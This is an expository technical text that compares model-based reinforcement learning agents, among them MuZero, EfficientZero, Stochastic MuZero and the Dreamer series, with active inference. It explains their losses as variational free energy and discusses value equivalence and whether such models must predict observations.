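A model that learns only from rewards, values and policies has little to learn from when rewards are rare. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to do many things right before scoring, MuZero scored 0, compared with about 4,750 for a human. MuZero probably failed partly because it seldom reached a reward, but its model also has almost nothing to predict until MuZero reaches one.

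Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, introduced EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that can learn from about two hours of play. Its most important change is a consistency loss. When the robot turns left, for example, its dynamics function predicts the latent state after the turn, and its representation function computes another latent state from the new camera image. The consistency loss pulls the predicted state towards the one computed from the image. EfficientZero applies it over five steps, as MuZero does with its other losses. Each comparison involves hundreds of numbers or more, whereas a reward is a single number.

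On 26 Atari games, EfficientZero reached 194% of the human score on average, compared with 56% for MuZero trained on the same amount of play. Without the consistency loss, its average fell to 88%. Removing either of its two other main changes lowered the average only to just under 150%.

To test what the latent states contained, Ye and colleagues then froze the trained networks and trained a separate decoder on their latent states. The decoder could reconstruct the current screen from the latent state that h computed, whether or not the networks had been trained with the consistency loss. So this state held a good deal of visual detail even when no part of the loss required it. When the networks had been trained with the consistency loss, the decoder could also recover the basic contents of future screens from the states that g predicted. Without that loss, the reconstructions of future screens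 failed.

EfficientZero therefore predicts something about what it will observe, but only in the form of its own latent state. A representation function that gave every image the same latent state would minimize the consistency loss, even though that state would contain no information about any image. The training method prevents this, and the need to predict rewards and values also works against it, but the latent state can still lose details that don't help reduce any of the losses. The decoder was a tool for the researchers, and EfficientZero doesn't use one when it plays.

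The consistency loss also does not always help. *LightZero* (2023), a benchmark of MuZero-style agents, found that it slowed early learning in tic-tac-toe. Successive positions in such a game differ by a single mark, so the model has less to learn from the loss.

### Stochastic MuZero adds chance

A deterministic dynamics function gives only one future for each sequence of actions. In terms of active inference, it is at best an extreme case of a transition probability, with all the probability on one next state. That suits chess, where a move has one result, but not backgammon, where the dice also affect what happens next. It can also fail when the agent can't see everything, because the effects of what is hidden look random to it.

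The failure can be subtle. Suppose a lamp just inside the left arm of the corridor is green on half of days and red on the rest. Going forward earns 1 if the lamp is green and −1 if it is red, and turning back earns 0. The robot has learned to go forward only on green, so in its stored experience "left, forward" has always earned 1, and a deterministic model trained on that experience will predict 1. But the robot can't see the lamp from the fork, so turning left and then obeying the lamp earns only 0.5 on average. If the right arm offered a guaranteed 0.8, the search would wrongly choose left.

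*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) identifies this problem in MuZero. The model's value for the first action alone is correct, but its values for longer sequences can be wrong because the later actions depended on what the agent had seen by then. MuZero still did surprisingly well in the paper's random environments, partly because its policy network can steer the search away from the misleading branches.

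*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2022) addressed the problem by introducing Stochastic MuZero, which splits each transition in two. The model first applies the action to get an "afterstate", the situation after the agent has acted but before the chance event. In backgammon, this is the board after a player has moved and before the opponent rolls. The model then assigns a probability to each of several chance outcomes, each of which leads to a different next latent state. The search tree alternates between actions and chance outcomes. The search selects actions with the same kind of formula as MuZero and samples chance outcomes from the predicted probabilities.

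The model learns to represent random outcomes, such as dice rolls, without being given a list of them. During training, another network assigns the next observation one of a fixed set of codes. The model learns to predict the probability of each code from the afterstate, without seeing that observation. Schrittwieser's blog post of the same title reports that the model came to use 21 codes in backgammon, the number of distinct rolls of two dice, and only one in Go, which has no randomness.

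Stochastic MuZero matched MuZero at Go and beat GNUbg Grandmaster, a leading backgammon program, with a much smaller search. It also did far better than MuZero at 2048, a puzzle game in which new tiles appear at random. Schrittwieser says it did better at 2048 than earlier programs that had a simulator of the game, while *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) reports an average score of about 510,000 for it and calls this comparable to other learning methods.

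This change brings MuZero closer to the discrete models of active inference than the other one does. Stochastic MuZero has probabilities for what happens after each action, much like the B array of the charging robot. Because the codes come from observations, it also predicts something about the next observation, but only which of a few categories it will fall into. For example, it could predict a roll of two sixes without predicting what the dice look like.

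### MuZero-style agents in 2025 and 2026

MuZero's approach is still in use, mostly in modified form. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MuZero as one of a family of agents that plan with learned models. Another member, Sampled MuZero, searches over a sample of the available actions, so it can be used for robots whose movements vary continuously. *OptionZero* (2025) lets the search treat a learned series of actions as a single step. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) compares versions of a puzzle game using a program based on Stochastic AlphaZero, which applies the afterstate idea to AlphaZero.

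The strongest recent result is in *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026), by Liu and Ye, who helped create EfficientZero, and their colleagues. They trained one agent to control a simulated humanoid robot on many tasks at once, including running, climbing stairs and getting through a maze. The agent solved or set the best score on 7 of 9 tasks for a robot without working hands, and on 10 of 14 for one with them. Overall, it outperformed other agents, including the third version of Dreamer. It has 16 million parameters, while its strongest competitor has a billion. It did worse at sitting, perhaps because its model is poor at predicting how parts of the body press against each other.

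This agent keeps the consistency loss and, unlike Dreamer, does not learn to reconstruct its observations. Its search starts with a set of candidate actions, gives each an equal number of simulations, drops the worse half, and repeats this until one is left. This procedure replaces choosing an action by visit counts. The policy network then learns to choose the remaining action. So the agent still compares imagined futures before it acts and trains on the result.

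In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) found that adding search to an agent that had been acting directly from its policy made it perform worse. Its model was about as accurate as that of a similar agent that benefits from search. The problem was that the agent had learned values for the actions its policy would take, and these values were often too high for the unusual actions that the search chose. When Chang and colleagues trained several value functions and used the lowest estimate, search improved performance, and the resulting agent outperformed the best existing ones across more than 50 tasks. They used a simpler kind of search than MuZero's, one that samples whole sequences of actions. MuZero may suffer less from this problem because its policy network is trained to imitate its search, which should keep the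 policy's actions close to those the search chooses.

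## How Dreamer learns its model and trains in imagination

Dreamer consists of three neural networks trained together. A world model predicts the outcomes of the agent's actions, a critic estimates the value of each latent state, and an actor, which is a policy in the reinforcement learning sense, chooses the actions. MuZero's model learns only from rewards, values and policies, whereas Dreamer's learns mostly by reconstructing what the agent observes. Hafner and colleagues blocked one learning signal at a time in the third version, DreamerV3, and found that its performance depended more on the reconstruction signal than on the reward and value signals.

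### The recurrent state-space model

The world model has a design called a recurrent state-space model, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* for an earlier agent, PlaNet. The latent state has two parts. One is a memory, h, which the model computes deterministically. The other, z, is a set of random variables whose values the model draws from a probability distribution. In the default size of DreamerV3, h contains 8,192 numbers and each variable in z has 64 possible values. With "~" for "drawn from", the parts of the model are:

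Sequence model: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

Dynamics predictor: zₜ ~ p(zₜ|hₜ)

Encoder: zₜ ~ q(zₜ|hₜ, oₜ)

Decoder: oₜ ~ p(oₜ|hₜ, zₜ)

Reward and continuation heads: rₜ ~ p(rₜ|hₜ, zₜ) and cₜ ~ p(cₜ|hₜ, zₜ)

Suppose the corridor robot has just turned left at the fork. Before the new camera image arrives, the sequence model updates the memory using the previous latent state and the action. The dynamics predictor then computes the prior state from the memory alone, which might assign 70% probability to a charger in this arm and 30% to an empty arm. When the image arrives, the encoder combines it with the memory to compute the posterior state, which might assign 99% to the charger. The decoder reconstructs the image from the memory and a value of z drawn from the posterior state, while the two heads predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

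Dreamer samples the prior state from a distribution, so the same actions can lead to different imagined futures. This helps with the lamp inside the left arm, which is green on half of days and caused errors in MuZero's deterministic model. A well-trained Dreamer would imagine a green lamp in about half of its rollouts and a red one in the rest. Its actor would go forward only on green, so the average return from turning left would be the correct 0.5.

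PlaNet needed both the random and the deterministic parts of its latent state. Without the random part, it did not learn its tasks at all, perhaps because even a deterministic task is unpredictable to an agent that can't see everything at the start. Without the deterministic part, the model had trouble retaining information for more than a few steps.

Most of Dreamer's components have counterparts in the charging robot's arrays. The decoder corresponds to A, the likelihood, and the sequence model and dynamics predictor together correspond to B, the transitions. The charging robot could compute the posterior exactly with Bayes' rule, whereas Dreamer's encoder learns to approximate it in a single pass.

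### Dreamer's loss as variational free energy

The definition of variational free energy given earlier was

F = Σ q(s) [ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

Since p(o, s) is the likelihood times the prior, its logarithm splits into two, and so does F:

F = Σ q(s) [ln q(s) − ln p(s)] − Σ q(s) ln p(o|s)

The first sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the agent's belief and its prior. It is zero if they are identical and grows as they become more different. The second sum, including its minus sign, measures how poorly the agent's beliefs about the states explain what it observed.

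The robot that saw a glow on the left wall is an example of how they trade off. Its prior probability that the charger was in the left arm was 70%, and the glow falls on the charger's side 80% of the time.

| Belief after the glow | Divergence from the prior | Failure to explain the glow | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% left, 50% right | 0.09 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 90% left, 10% right | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

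The correct belief is slightly further from the prior, but it explains the glow so much better that its free energy is less than half as large.

To get Dreamer's version, we replace the hidden state s with z and condition everything on the memory h:

Fₜ = KL[q(zₜ|hₜ, oₜ) ‖ p(zₜ|hₜ)] − E[ln p(oₜ|hₜ, zₜ)]

where E is the average over values of z drawn from the encoder. The first term is the divergence between posterior state and prior state. The second is the reconstruction error. If the decoder's output is the center of a Gaussian distribution with a variance of 1, then −ln p(o|h, z) equals half the squared difference between the real image and the reconstructed one, plus a constant. A pixel with a true brightness of 0.8 that the decoder renders as 0.5 adds 0.045.

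The sum of Fₜ over a sequence is an upper bound on the surprise of all the observations, given the actions. In the PlaNet paper, Hafner and colleagues derived the same expression with the opposite sign, as a lower bound on the log probability of the observations. Maximizing this lower bound, as machine learning researchers do, is the same calculation as minimizing free energy in active inference.

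Dreamer's loss also contains errors for the reward and the continuation signal. They fit the formula if we count these signals as part of the observation. This holds even though the encoder receives only the sensory input, because free energy bounds surprise for any belief q, however the agent arrives at it.

### Weights and clipping

DreamerV3 minimizes a modified version of this quantity:

L = prediction errors + max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p]) + 0.1 × max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

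The prediction errors cover the observation, the reward and the continuation signal. The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means that training treats whatever is inside the brackets as fixed. So the first divergence term moves the prior state towards the posterior state, and the second moves the posterior state towards the prior state, at a tenth of the strength. If both weights were 1 and there were no clipping, their sum would have the same gradient as the divergence in F.

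The clipping, max(1, …), switches off each term once the divergence falls below 1 nat, or about 1.44 bits. Hafner and colleagues added it because a model can make its latent states easy to predict by leaving out information about the input. The small weight on the second term has a similar purpose, and it lets the same setting work both for games in which a single pixel matters and for 3D scenes full of irrelevant detail. They tested DreamerV3's robustness by removing techniques one at a time, and those that shape the divergence terms mattered most.

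Both changes make the encoder more confident than Bayes' rule allows. With the prior and the likelihood held fixed, a weight of 0.1 on the divergence has the same effect on the best belief as seeing the same evidence ten times. After one glow, the robot's odds in favor of the left arm should be about 9 to 1, but the 0.1 weight would raise them to more than 2 million to 1. The clipping alone would also let the robot become certain, because certainty about the left arm is only 0.36 nats from its prior, which is too small a divergence to be penalized. DreamerV3 mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into its beliefs, which would limit the robot to 99.5%. In real training, the decoder and the dynamics predictor also adapt, so the effect on Dreamer's beliefs is harder to work out.

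The loss is still an upper bound on surprise, apart from constants, because clipping and the extra 0.1 can only raise it above F. But minimizing the loss is no longer guaranteed to bring Dreamer's beliefs closer to the Bayesian posterior. PlaNet and the first Dreamer stayed closer to the original formula, with a weight of 1 on the divergence and clipping at 3 nats.

This matters more for calling Dreamer's perception Bayesian than for calling its model generative, because the decoder and dynamics predictor supply a likelihood and a prior however Dreamer trains them. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) and other papers make a more serious change by removing the decoder.

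### Training in imagination

*Dream to Control*, by Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), introduced the first Dreamer and its method for learning behavior. The world model computes a posterior state for each step in stored sequences of the agent's observations and actions, and each state becomes the start of a rollout. Each update in this version used 50 sequences of 50 steps, giving 2,500 starting points.

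From each starting point, the actor picks an action, the sequence model updates the memory, and the dynamics predictor supplies the next z. There is no new image, so Dreamer uses the prior state instead of the posterior state. The rollout ends after 15 steps. Dreamer doesn't need the decoder for this, and not generating images lets it run thousands of rollouts in parallel.

It then works backwards through each rollout to compute a return for every step. In the notation of Morihira and colleagues, who kept this part of DreamerV3 unchanged, the return is

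Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁]

Here r is the predicted reward, γ the discount factor and v the critic's value. The continuation signal c is 1 if the episode goes on and 0 if it ends. The parameter λ, which is 0.95 in DreamerV3, sets how much weight the return gives to the rest of the rollout relative to the critic's estimate for the next state. At the end of the rollout, the critic's value replaces the return from all later steps.

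Suppose one rollout starts from a stored moment at the fork. The charger is now three moves away, down the right arm, and reaching it ends the episode. The actor still gives left a probability of 60% and right 40%, but in this rollout it samples right. The discount factor is 0.9, as in the earlier examples.

| Step | Action | Predicted reward | Continues? | Critic's value before the move | Return |
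|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 2 | Forward | 0 | Yes | 0.6 | 0.89 |
| 3 | Forward | 1 | No | 0.7 | 1.00 |

The last return is the reward of 1. The one before it is 0.9 × (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 1), or about 0.89, and the first is 0.9 × (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.89), or about 0.78. If the rollout had ended after two moves, before the robot reached the charger, the critic's value of 0.7 would have replaced the return of 1, and the first return would have been about 0.57.

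The critic's estimate at the fork was 0.5 and the rollout returned 0.78, so training raises the estimate towards 0.78 and makes the actor more likely to turn right in this state. In another rollout from the fork, the actor might sample "left", reach an empty arm and get a return of 0.2, and training would then make left less likely. If the world model has learned where the charger is, the actor becomes more likely to turn right than left over many updates, even if the robot has not turned right since the charger moved.

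The first Dreamer improved its actor by calculating how a small change in each imagined action would change the values of later imagined states. It could do this because neural networks compute every step of the rollout. DreamerV3 instead makes an action more likely if its return is above the critic's estimate and less likely if it is below. The size of the change is proportional to the difference, scaled down when returns vary widely. DreamerV3 also gives the actor a small bonus for keeping its choices random. The actor learns only from imagined rollouts, while DreamerV3's critic also learns from stored real sequences, which are given less weight.

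Dreamer learns its world model by minimizing a version of free energy. It then trains its actor on a separate objective, maximizing reward, which doesn't involve free energy. After training, the agent acts by running the encoder and the actor, without rollouts.

### From *World Models* to Dreamer 4

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* credits David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2018 paper *World Models* with popularizing the training of a controller inside a learned model. According to Oh, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the parts of their agent one after another. One network learned to compress single images into codes, a second learned to predict the next code, and a small controller then learned to act using both. The first network had no memory, so it would give two identical stretches of corridor wall the same code, even if the robot had just turned left before seeing one and right before seeing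 the other. Dreamer's encoder receives the memory along with the image, so it can give the two stretches different codes.

PlaNet trained all parts of its world model together. Using camera images, it outperformed A3C, an older model-free method, on six simulated control tasks with less than 1% as many episodes. On most of the tasks, it came close to D4PG, a stronger model-free method. PlaNet planned at every step instead of using an actor.

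The first Dreamer kept PlaNet's model and added the actor and the critic. On 20 control tasks with a maximum score of 1,000, it averaged 823 after 5 million steps, compared with 332 for PlaNet. D4PG averaged 786 after 100 million steps. DreamerV2 (2020) surpassed human performance on Atari games. It replaced the continuous variables in z with ones that each take one of a fixed set of values, which improved performance, according to *MuDreamer* (2024).

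DreamerV3, published in *Nature* in 2025, uses the same settings for more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots. Overall, it outperformed MuZero on Atari with a fraction of the computing power. In Montezuma's Revenge, DreamerV3 scored 1,852 and MuZero scored 0. DreamerV3's world model can learn from images long before the first reward, which may have helped. But this game is poor evidence for the benefits of a model, because PPO, a standard model-free method, scored 2,368 in the same comparison.

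Dreamer's best-known result is in Minecraft, where a player has to obtain eleven other items, such as planks and an iron pickaxe, before a diamond. Hafner and colleagues trained ten agents, each for the equivalent of about 100 days of play, and every one of them found at least one diamond. None of the other methods they tested found any. By the end of training, the agents still obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes.

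Dreamer 4, presented in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), learned Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing, without playing the game itself. It trained first to predict the video, then to imitate the players, and finally to improve on them in imagination. It reached diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%. We can't compare its diamond rate directly with DreamerV3's, because DreamerV3 had half as much time per episode and simpler controls. In the paper's own comparison, imagination training improved on imitation alone at every milestone, and by more at the harder ones.

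The model also needed little data on actions to learn to predict their effects. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of it on all the recorded video but included the players' keystrokes and mouse movements for only part of it. Including 100 hours of actions improved the model's accuracy by at least 85% as much as including them all. In another test, people tried to do 16 tasks inside the model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, while the model generated what they saw in response to their keystrokes. They succeeded at 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model of Minecraft.

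Dreamer 4 no longer uses the recurrent state-space model. An autoencoder compresses each video frame, and a transformer, the type of network used in large language models, predicts the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions. It starts each prediction from random noise and removes the noise in four steps, so different noise can produce different futures. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey since updated to cover Dreamer 4, notes that the new model is slower to sample from but accurate enough to train a policy without further real experience.

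With this change, the training losses no longer correspond to free energy, as they did, with some distortion, from PlaNet to DreamerV3. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct frames, and the transformer learns separately to recover clean compressed frames from noisy ones. Neither loss contains a divergence between a posterior and a prior over states. Dreamer 4 is still a generative model, because it has a distribution over what comes next and a decoder that turns it into images, but it learns by a different method from the one active inference prescribes.

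### A single objective for action and perception

Dreamer's world model and its actor have different objectives, whereas active inference aims to derive perception and action from a single model. In *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), with Friston among the co-authors, proposed one objective that covers both kinds of agent:

KL[p(x, z) ‖ τ(x, z)]

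Here x is everything the agent senses, and z is its internal variables, such as latent states and actions. The distribution p is the actual distribution of these variables. The target distribution τ represents both the agent's model of the world and its preferences. An agent can reduce the divergence by perception, which fits its beliefs to the inputs it has received, or by action, which makes future inputs fit the target. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) explains that only the future involves control, because the agent's actions can still change what it will observe.

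Dreamer's world model and actor both have a counterpart here. For stored data, which the agent can't change, the divergence equals the average variational free energy plus a constant. Without its loss weights and clipping, Dreamer would learn its world model by minimizing this divergence. If the target instead favors inputs with high rewards, and the agent's actions are the only internal variables, minimizing the divergence means maximizing reward while keeping the actions varied, which is roughly what DreamerV3's actor does.

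If an agent has latent states and can influence its future inputs, the joint objective for past and future also rewards it for seeking inputs that are informative about those states. Hafner, who is Dreamer's lead author, and his colleagues conclude that an agent that infers latent states should also explore to learn more about them, because otherwise its objectives for the past and the future are inconsistent with each other. The standard Dreamer actor's objective has no term for this exploration, so Dreamer falls short of the unified agent they describe.

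*Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) confirms part of the mathematics. The joint divergence is never smaller than the divergence between the observations an agent receives and those it prefers, so an agent that makes the joint divergence small also makes the divergence between observations small.

The framework also differs from active inference in three ways, which Hafner and colleagues describe in an appendix. First, their agent tries to match the target distribution, whereas an active inference agent tries to make its inputs as probable as possible. Suppose a robot's target gives the left arm 70% and the right arm 30%, and the robot has nothing more to learn. It would divide its time in those proportions if it matched the target, but stay on the left if it maximized probability. Many active inference agents, including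 the maze agent, choose at random among plans, which reduces this difference. Second, active inference uses expected free energy to rank plans and variational free energy for everything else, whereas this framework uses one quantity throughout. Third, typical active inference agents score every possible plan. The maze agent had sixteen plans, but an agent with 18 Atari actions and a horizon of 15 steps would have nearly seven billion billion.

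This shows that one can write the objectives of agents like Dreamer and of active inference in the same form and say exactly where they differ, but it is weak evidence that Dreamer is an active inference agent. The paper contains no experiments, and Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can describe any system if one places no limits on the target. One can then choose whatever the system already does as the target. Friston's claim about lasting things, which covered even a drop of oil, had the same weakness.

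The framework also places few constraints on how an agent uses its model. Hafner and colleagues allow an agent to estimate its future inputs by planning with a world model, by acting and recording what happens, or by replaying old experience. An agent that replays old experience can minimize the same objective as one that plans, even if it imagines nothing.

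## Whether a generative model must predict observations

DreamerV3's decoder provides the observation likelihood, p(o|s), that active inference requires. MuZero and several 2026 versions of Dreamer have no decoder. Whether these agents fail the first of the four conditions depends on what the likelihood contributes. The theory behind MuZero's kind of model shows how much a model can leave out while still allowing an agent to plan well.

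### What value equivalence requires

Many reinforcement learning methods compute values by repeating a step called the Bellman update. It starts from a policy π and a function v that gives every state a number, and it replaces the number for state s with

T v(s) = Σ π(a|s) [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) v(s′)]

where the sums run over actions a and next states s′. The new number is the expected reward for the next action plus the discounted number of the state that follows. Whatever numbers v starts with, repeating the update brings them closer and closer to the true values of the policy.

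*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm et al., 2020) defines two models as value equivalent if they give the same Bellman updates for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions that assign a number to each state. A learned model is value equivalent to the real environment if its updates match the environment's. The definition doesn't mention observations, and it doesn't require the model to predict the right next states, only the right average of each function over those states.

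Suppose the corridor robot stands at a bend with a door beyond it. The door is red on half of days and blue on the rest, and the charger is behind it either way. Going forward from the bend brings the robot to the door and earns 0. Going forward again earns 1 and ends the trip. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that always goes forward has a value of 1 at either door, so the update at the bend gives 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.9. Two simpler models give the same answer:

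| | What follows "forward" at the bend | Value at the bend | Probability of seeing red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Red door 50%, blue door 50% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Model with a false color | Red door 100% | 0.9 | 1 |
| Merged model | Door 100% | 0.9 | Undefined |

The merged model has one state for both doors. It leads the robot to the right action but contains no information about the doors' colors. The model with the false color plans just as well, although its predictions of what the robot will see are wrong on half the days.

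A larger set of functions would reveal the false color. If a function gives the red door 1 and the blue door 0, the environment's update at the bend is 0.45, while the false model's is still 0.9. This is the value function of a policy that goes through red doors and waits forever at blue ones, so ignoring color is harmless only if the robot treats the doors alike. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions shrinks the set of qualifying models until only a perfect model of the transitions remains. In a world with ten states and two actions, two suitable policies and ten suitable functions are enough to leave only the perfect model.

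Engineers usually want to stop well before that point, because a small network can't model everything. In experiments on simple problems, such as moving between four rooms and balancing a pole, value-equivalent models led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state as accurately as possible. The advantage was greatest when the models had little capacity.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) then weakened the requirement. A properly value-equivalent model only has to give each policy in the set its correct values. Many models can do this even for the set of all policies, and a policy that is optimal in any of them is also optimal in the environment. One such model of the four rooms allowed diagonal moves that the environment did not, but its errors cancelled out, so every policy still had the right value.

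Grimm and colleagues also show that a simplified form of MuZero's loss limits how far its model can be from proper value equivalence for MuZero's current policy. The guarantee of optimal planning requires correct values for all deterministic policies, which the loss does not enforce. When they also trained the model on the values of MuZero's earlier policies, MuZero's median score across 57 Atari games improved slightly.

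### The strict reading

Taken literally, the definition of a generative model excludes MuZero. Variational free energy compares a belief with the joint distribution p(o, s), and MuZero has no such distribution for screens or boards. If the robot at the bend considers red and blue equally likely, seeing red has a surprise of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The merged model does not define a probability for red, so the surprise, an upper bound on it, and the information the robot could expect to gain by looking are all undefined.

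MuZero's representation function also can't be judged by Bayes' rule, the standard that active inference sets for perception. If a robot with a likelihood misinterprets a glow on the wall, Bayes' rule determines what it should have believed. MuZero has no model of how images arise, so its representation function can't infer a latent state by inverting one. The function instead compresses the image into a latent state, and the right state is whichever one leads to good predictions of reward, value and policy.

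However, active inference researchers have built an agent that never reconstructs an image. In *Contrastive Active Inference*, Mazzaglia, Verbelen and Dhoedt (2021) add ln p(o), the log probability of the observation, to the usual free energy and treat it as a constant. The likelihood then appears only in the ratio p(o|s)/p(o), which measures how much more probable an observation is in a given state than overall. A critic network learns to estimate the logarithm of this ratio by distinguishing the observation that belongs to a state from others. Apart from the constant, the resulting loss is an upper bound on free energy. On image-based tasks, the agent did notably better than a version with a decoder and was less affected by distracting backgrounds.

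The critic retains most of what the likelihood provides. For the glow on the left wall, the ratio is 0.8/0.62, or 1.29. Multiplying the prior of 0.7 by this ratio gives the correct posterior, 0.90, so the robot can infer the cause without knowing the likelihood. But it would also need the 62% to predict how often it will see the glow.

A defender of the strict reading can therefore accept this agent, because its model still relates states to observations, while excluding MuZero, which has no critic either. But this changes the requirement from generating observations to measuring how well an observation fits a state.

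### Reward as the observation

On a more liberal reading, the formula for free energy stays the same but the reward counts as the observation, since it too comes from outside the agent. The squared error in predicting the reward then becomes a Gaussian log-likelihood, just as the reconstruction error does for Dreamer's decoder.

In Atari, MuZero doesn't need this translation, because it already outputs a probability distribution over reward levels. For a reward that falls exactly on one level, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that level. Over three steps, the model is

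p(r₁, r₂, r₃ | s⁰, a₁, a₂, a₃) = p(r₁|s⁰, a₁) p(r₂|s¹, a₂) p(r₃|s², a₃)

One could draw a reward from each factor to get an artificial history of rewards, so this is a generative model of a one-dimensional outcome. There are precedents in active inference. Mazzaglia and colleagues note that several experiments in the field used rewards from the environment in place of the agent's preferred outcomes, although they consider this a waste of the theory's potential.

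MuZero's other two outputs don't fit this reading. The policy target, and in Atari part of the value target, is MuZero's own estimate rather than an outcome in the world. A value is still a forecast of real rewards, as a supporter of the liberal reading could reply, but it also depends on what the agent will do. If the robot adopted a policy of always turning back at the bend, its value there would fall from 0.9 to 0 even though the corridor hadn't changed.

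The liberal reading therefore has to rely on reward predictions in Atari and, in board games, on predictions of the winner, which is only one outcome per game.

Even in Atari, this gives MuZero much less than a generative model in the sense of active inference. Its latent states are deterministic, so the belief about each predicted state equals the prior, the divergence between them is zero, and free energy is just the surprise of the reward, which leaves nothing for perception to infer. MuZero's representation function takes in screens and actions, while its model predicts rewards, so MuZero never uses an outcome it models to work out which state it is in. Dreamer's encoder, by contrast, receives the same images that its decoder learns to predict.

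### A stand-in for consequences

On the functional reading, Friston's argument requires a system that can work out the consequences of its actions, and any internal representation of those consequences is enough, whether or not it fits the formula. Both papers on value equivalence cite the similar view that a capable agent needs a model that allows counterfactual reasoning, and then examine how little that model has to contain. MuZero's latent state after "left" differs from its latent state after "right", and its search chooses between the two actions by comparing the predicted rewards and values of each.

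We can require that an agent be able to chain its stand-ins for consequences, feeding the result of one imagined action into the next. MuZero can do this with actions in orders it has never tried. A model-free robot that has learned a value of 0.81 for turning left and 0.59 for turning right can't, because a table of action values gives no result to feed into the next action. Without this requirement, the robot's two numbers would also qualify, which seems too broad.

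The model with diagonal moves is a harder case. Its predictions can be chained and it gives every policy the right value, but the paths it predicts are impossible. It represents how good the consequences are without representing the consequences themselves. If MuZero's latent states were like this, it would be generous to say that MuZero has a generative model even in the functional sense. So it matters whether those states contain any information about the board or the screen.

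### Adding a decoder to MuZero

Guei, Ju and colleagues tested this in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024). They trained small versions of MuZero with a decoder on 9-by-9 Go, Gomoku (five-in-a-row) and three Atari games. They trained the decoder jointly with the other networks, so its errors also shaped the latent states. For the Atari games, they also used EfficientZero's consistency loss. For comparison, they trained the same agents with the decoder's loss switched off.

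| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go (Elo rating) | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku (Elo rating) | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout (score) | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman (score) | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong (score) | 19.7 | 20.1 |

The Elo ratings come from 200 games against the agent without a decoder, whose rating Guei and colleagues fixed at 1,000. A lead of 89 points means winning about 62% of games. The decoder probably didn't cause this lead, because the rating in Go varied without a clear trend, from 919 to 1,131, when they changed the weights of the decoder and consistency losses. They conclude that the decoder makes no significant difference to how well MuZero plays. Hamrick and colleagues had earlier found the same for an added observation loss.

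They then decoded latent states after 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 imagined steps and compared the results with the real boards and screens. At 0 steps, the decoded boards had stones in the right places for positions from late in training. The Atari screens had roughly the right outlines, but the ball was sometimes missing in Breakout and the ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurry. The decoded boards stayed accurate for a few steps and were blurry by 20. The Atari screens got worse sooner, especially for small moving objects such as the ball in Pong. Sequences of decoded Atari screens followed the real game for up to five steps, the length of the rollouts used to train MuZero, but not over one long rollout. Sequences of decoded boards kept following the real game over a long rollout, despite some mistakes.

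A search tree from Gomoku shows that MuZero can predict the right value for a state that does not decode to a clear board. The decoder produced accurate boards for legal positions but blurry ones for impossible positions, such as those after a stone was placed on an occupied point or a move was made after the end of the game. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the predicted value still favored Black. On average, values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of a game.

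These results show that MuZero can learn to predict observations without playing worse, but they don't show that it normally does. Ye and colleagues had tested latent states trained without a decoder. When the consistency loss was also left out, they could reconstruct the current screen from these states but not future screens. The imagined states in standard Atari MuZero therefore probably contain much less information about future screens than the ones in Guei and colleagues' models.

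### Dreamers without a decoder

In 2026, three teams ran the opposite experiment on Dreamer, replacing reconstruction with losses that compare embeddings, the vectors into which a network compresses images. Reconstruction gives every pixel equal weight, and a four-pixel target makes up only about a thousandth of a 64 by 64 image, so a model can reconstruct most of the image well and still miss the target the agent needs to see.

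*Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) trains the model to predict the embedding of the next image from its memory. They tested the agent on Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft whose score gives extra weight to achievements that agents rarely reach. The agent scored 16.2% and DreamerV3 scored 14.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its total reward was 9.8, lower than DreamerV3's 11.7.

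Removing reconstruction without replacing it reduced the Crafter score to 3.2%. Predicting embeddings without letting the reward predictions shape the world model still gave 12.7%. Dreamer's latent states therefore depend heavily on learning from images, but the learning signal doesn't have to be the image itself.

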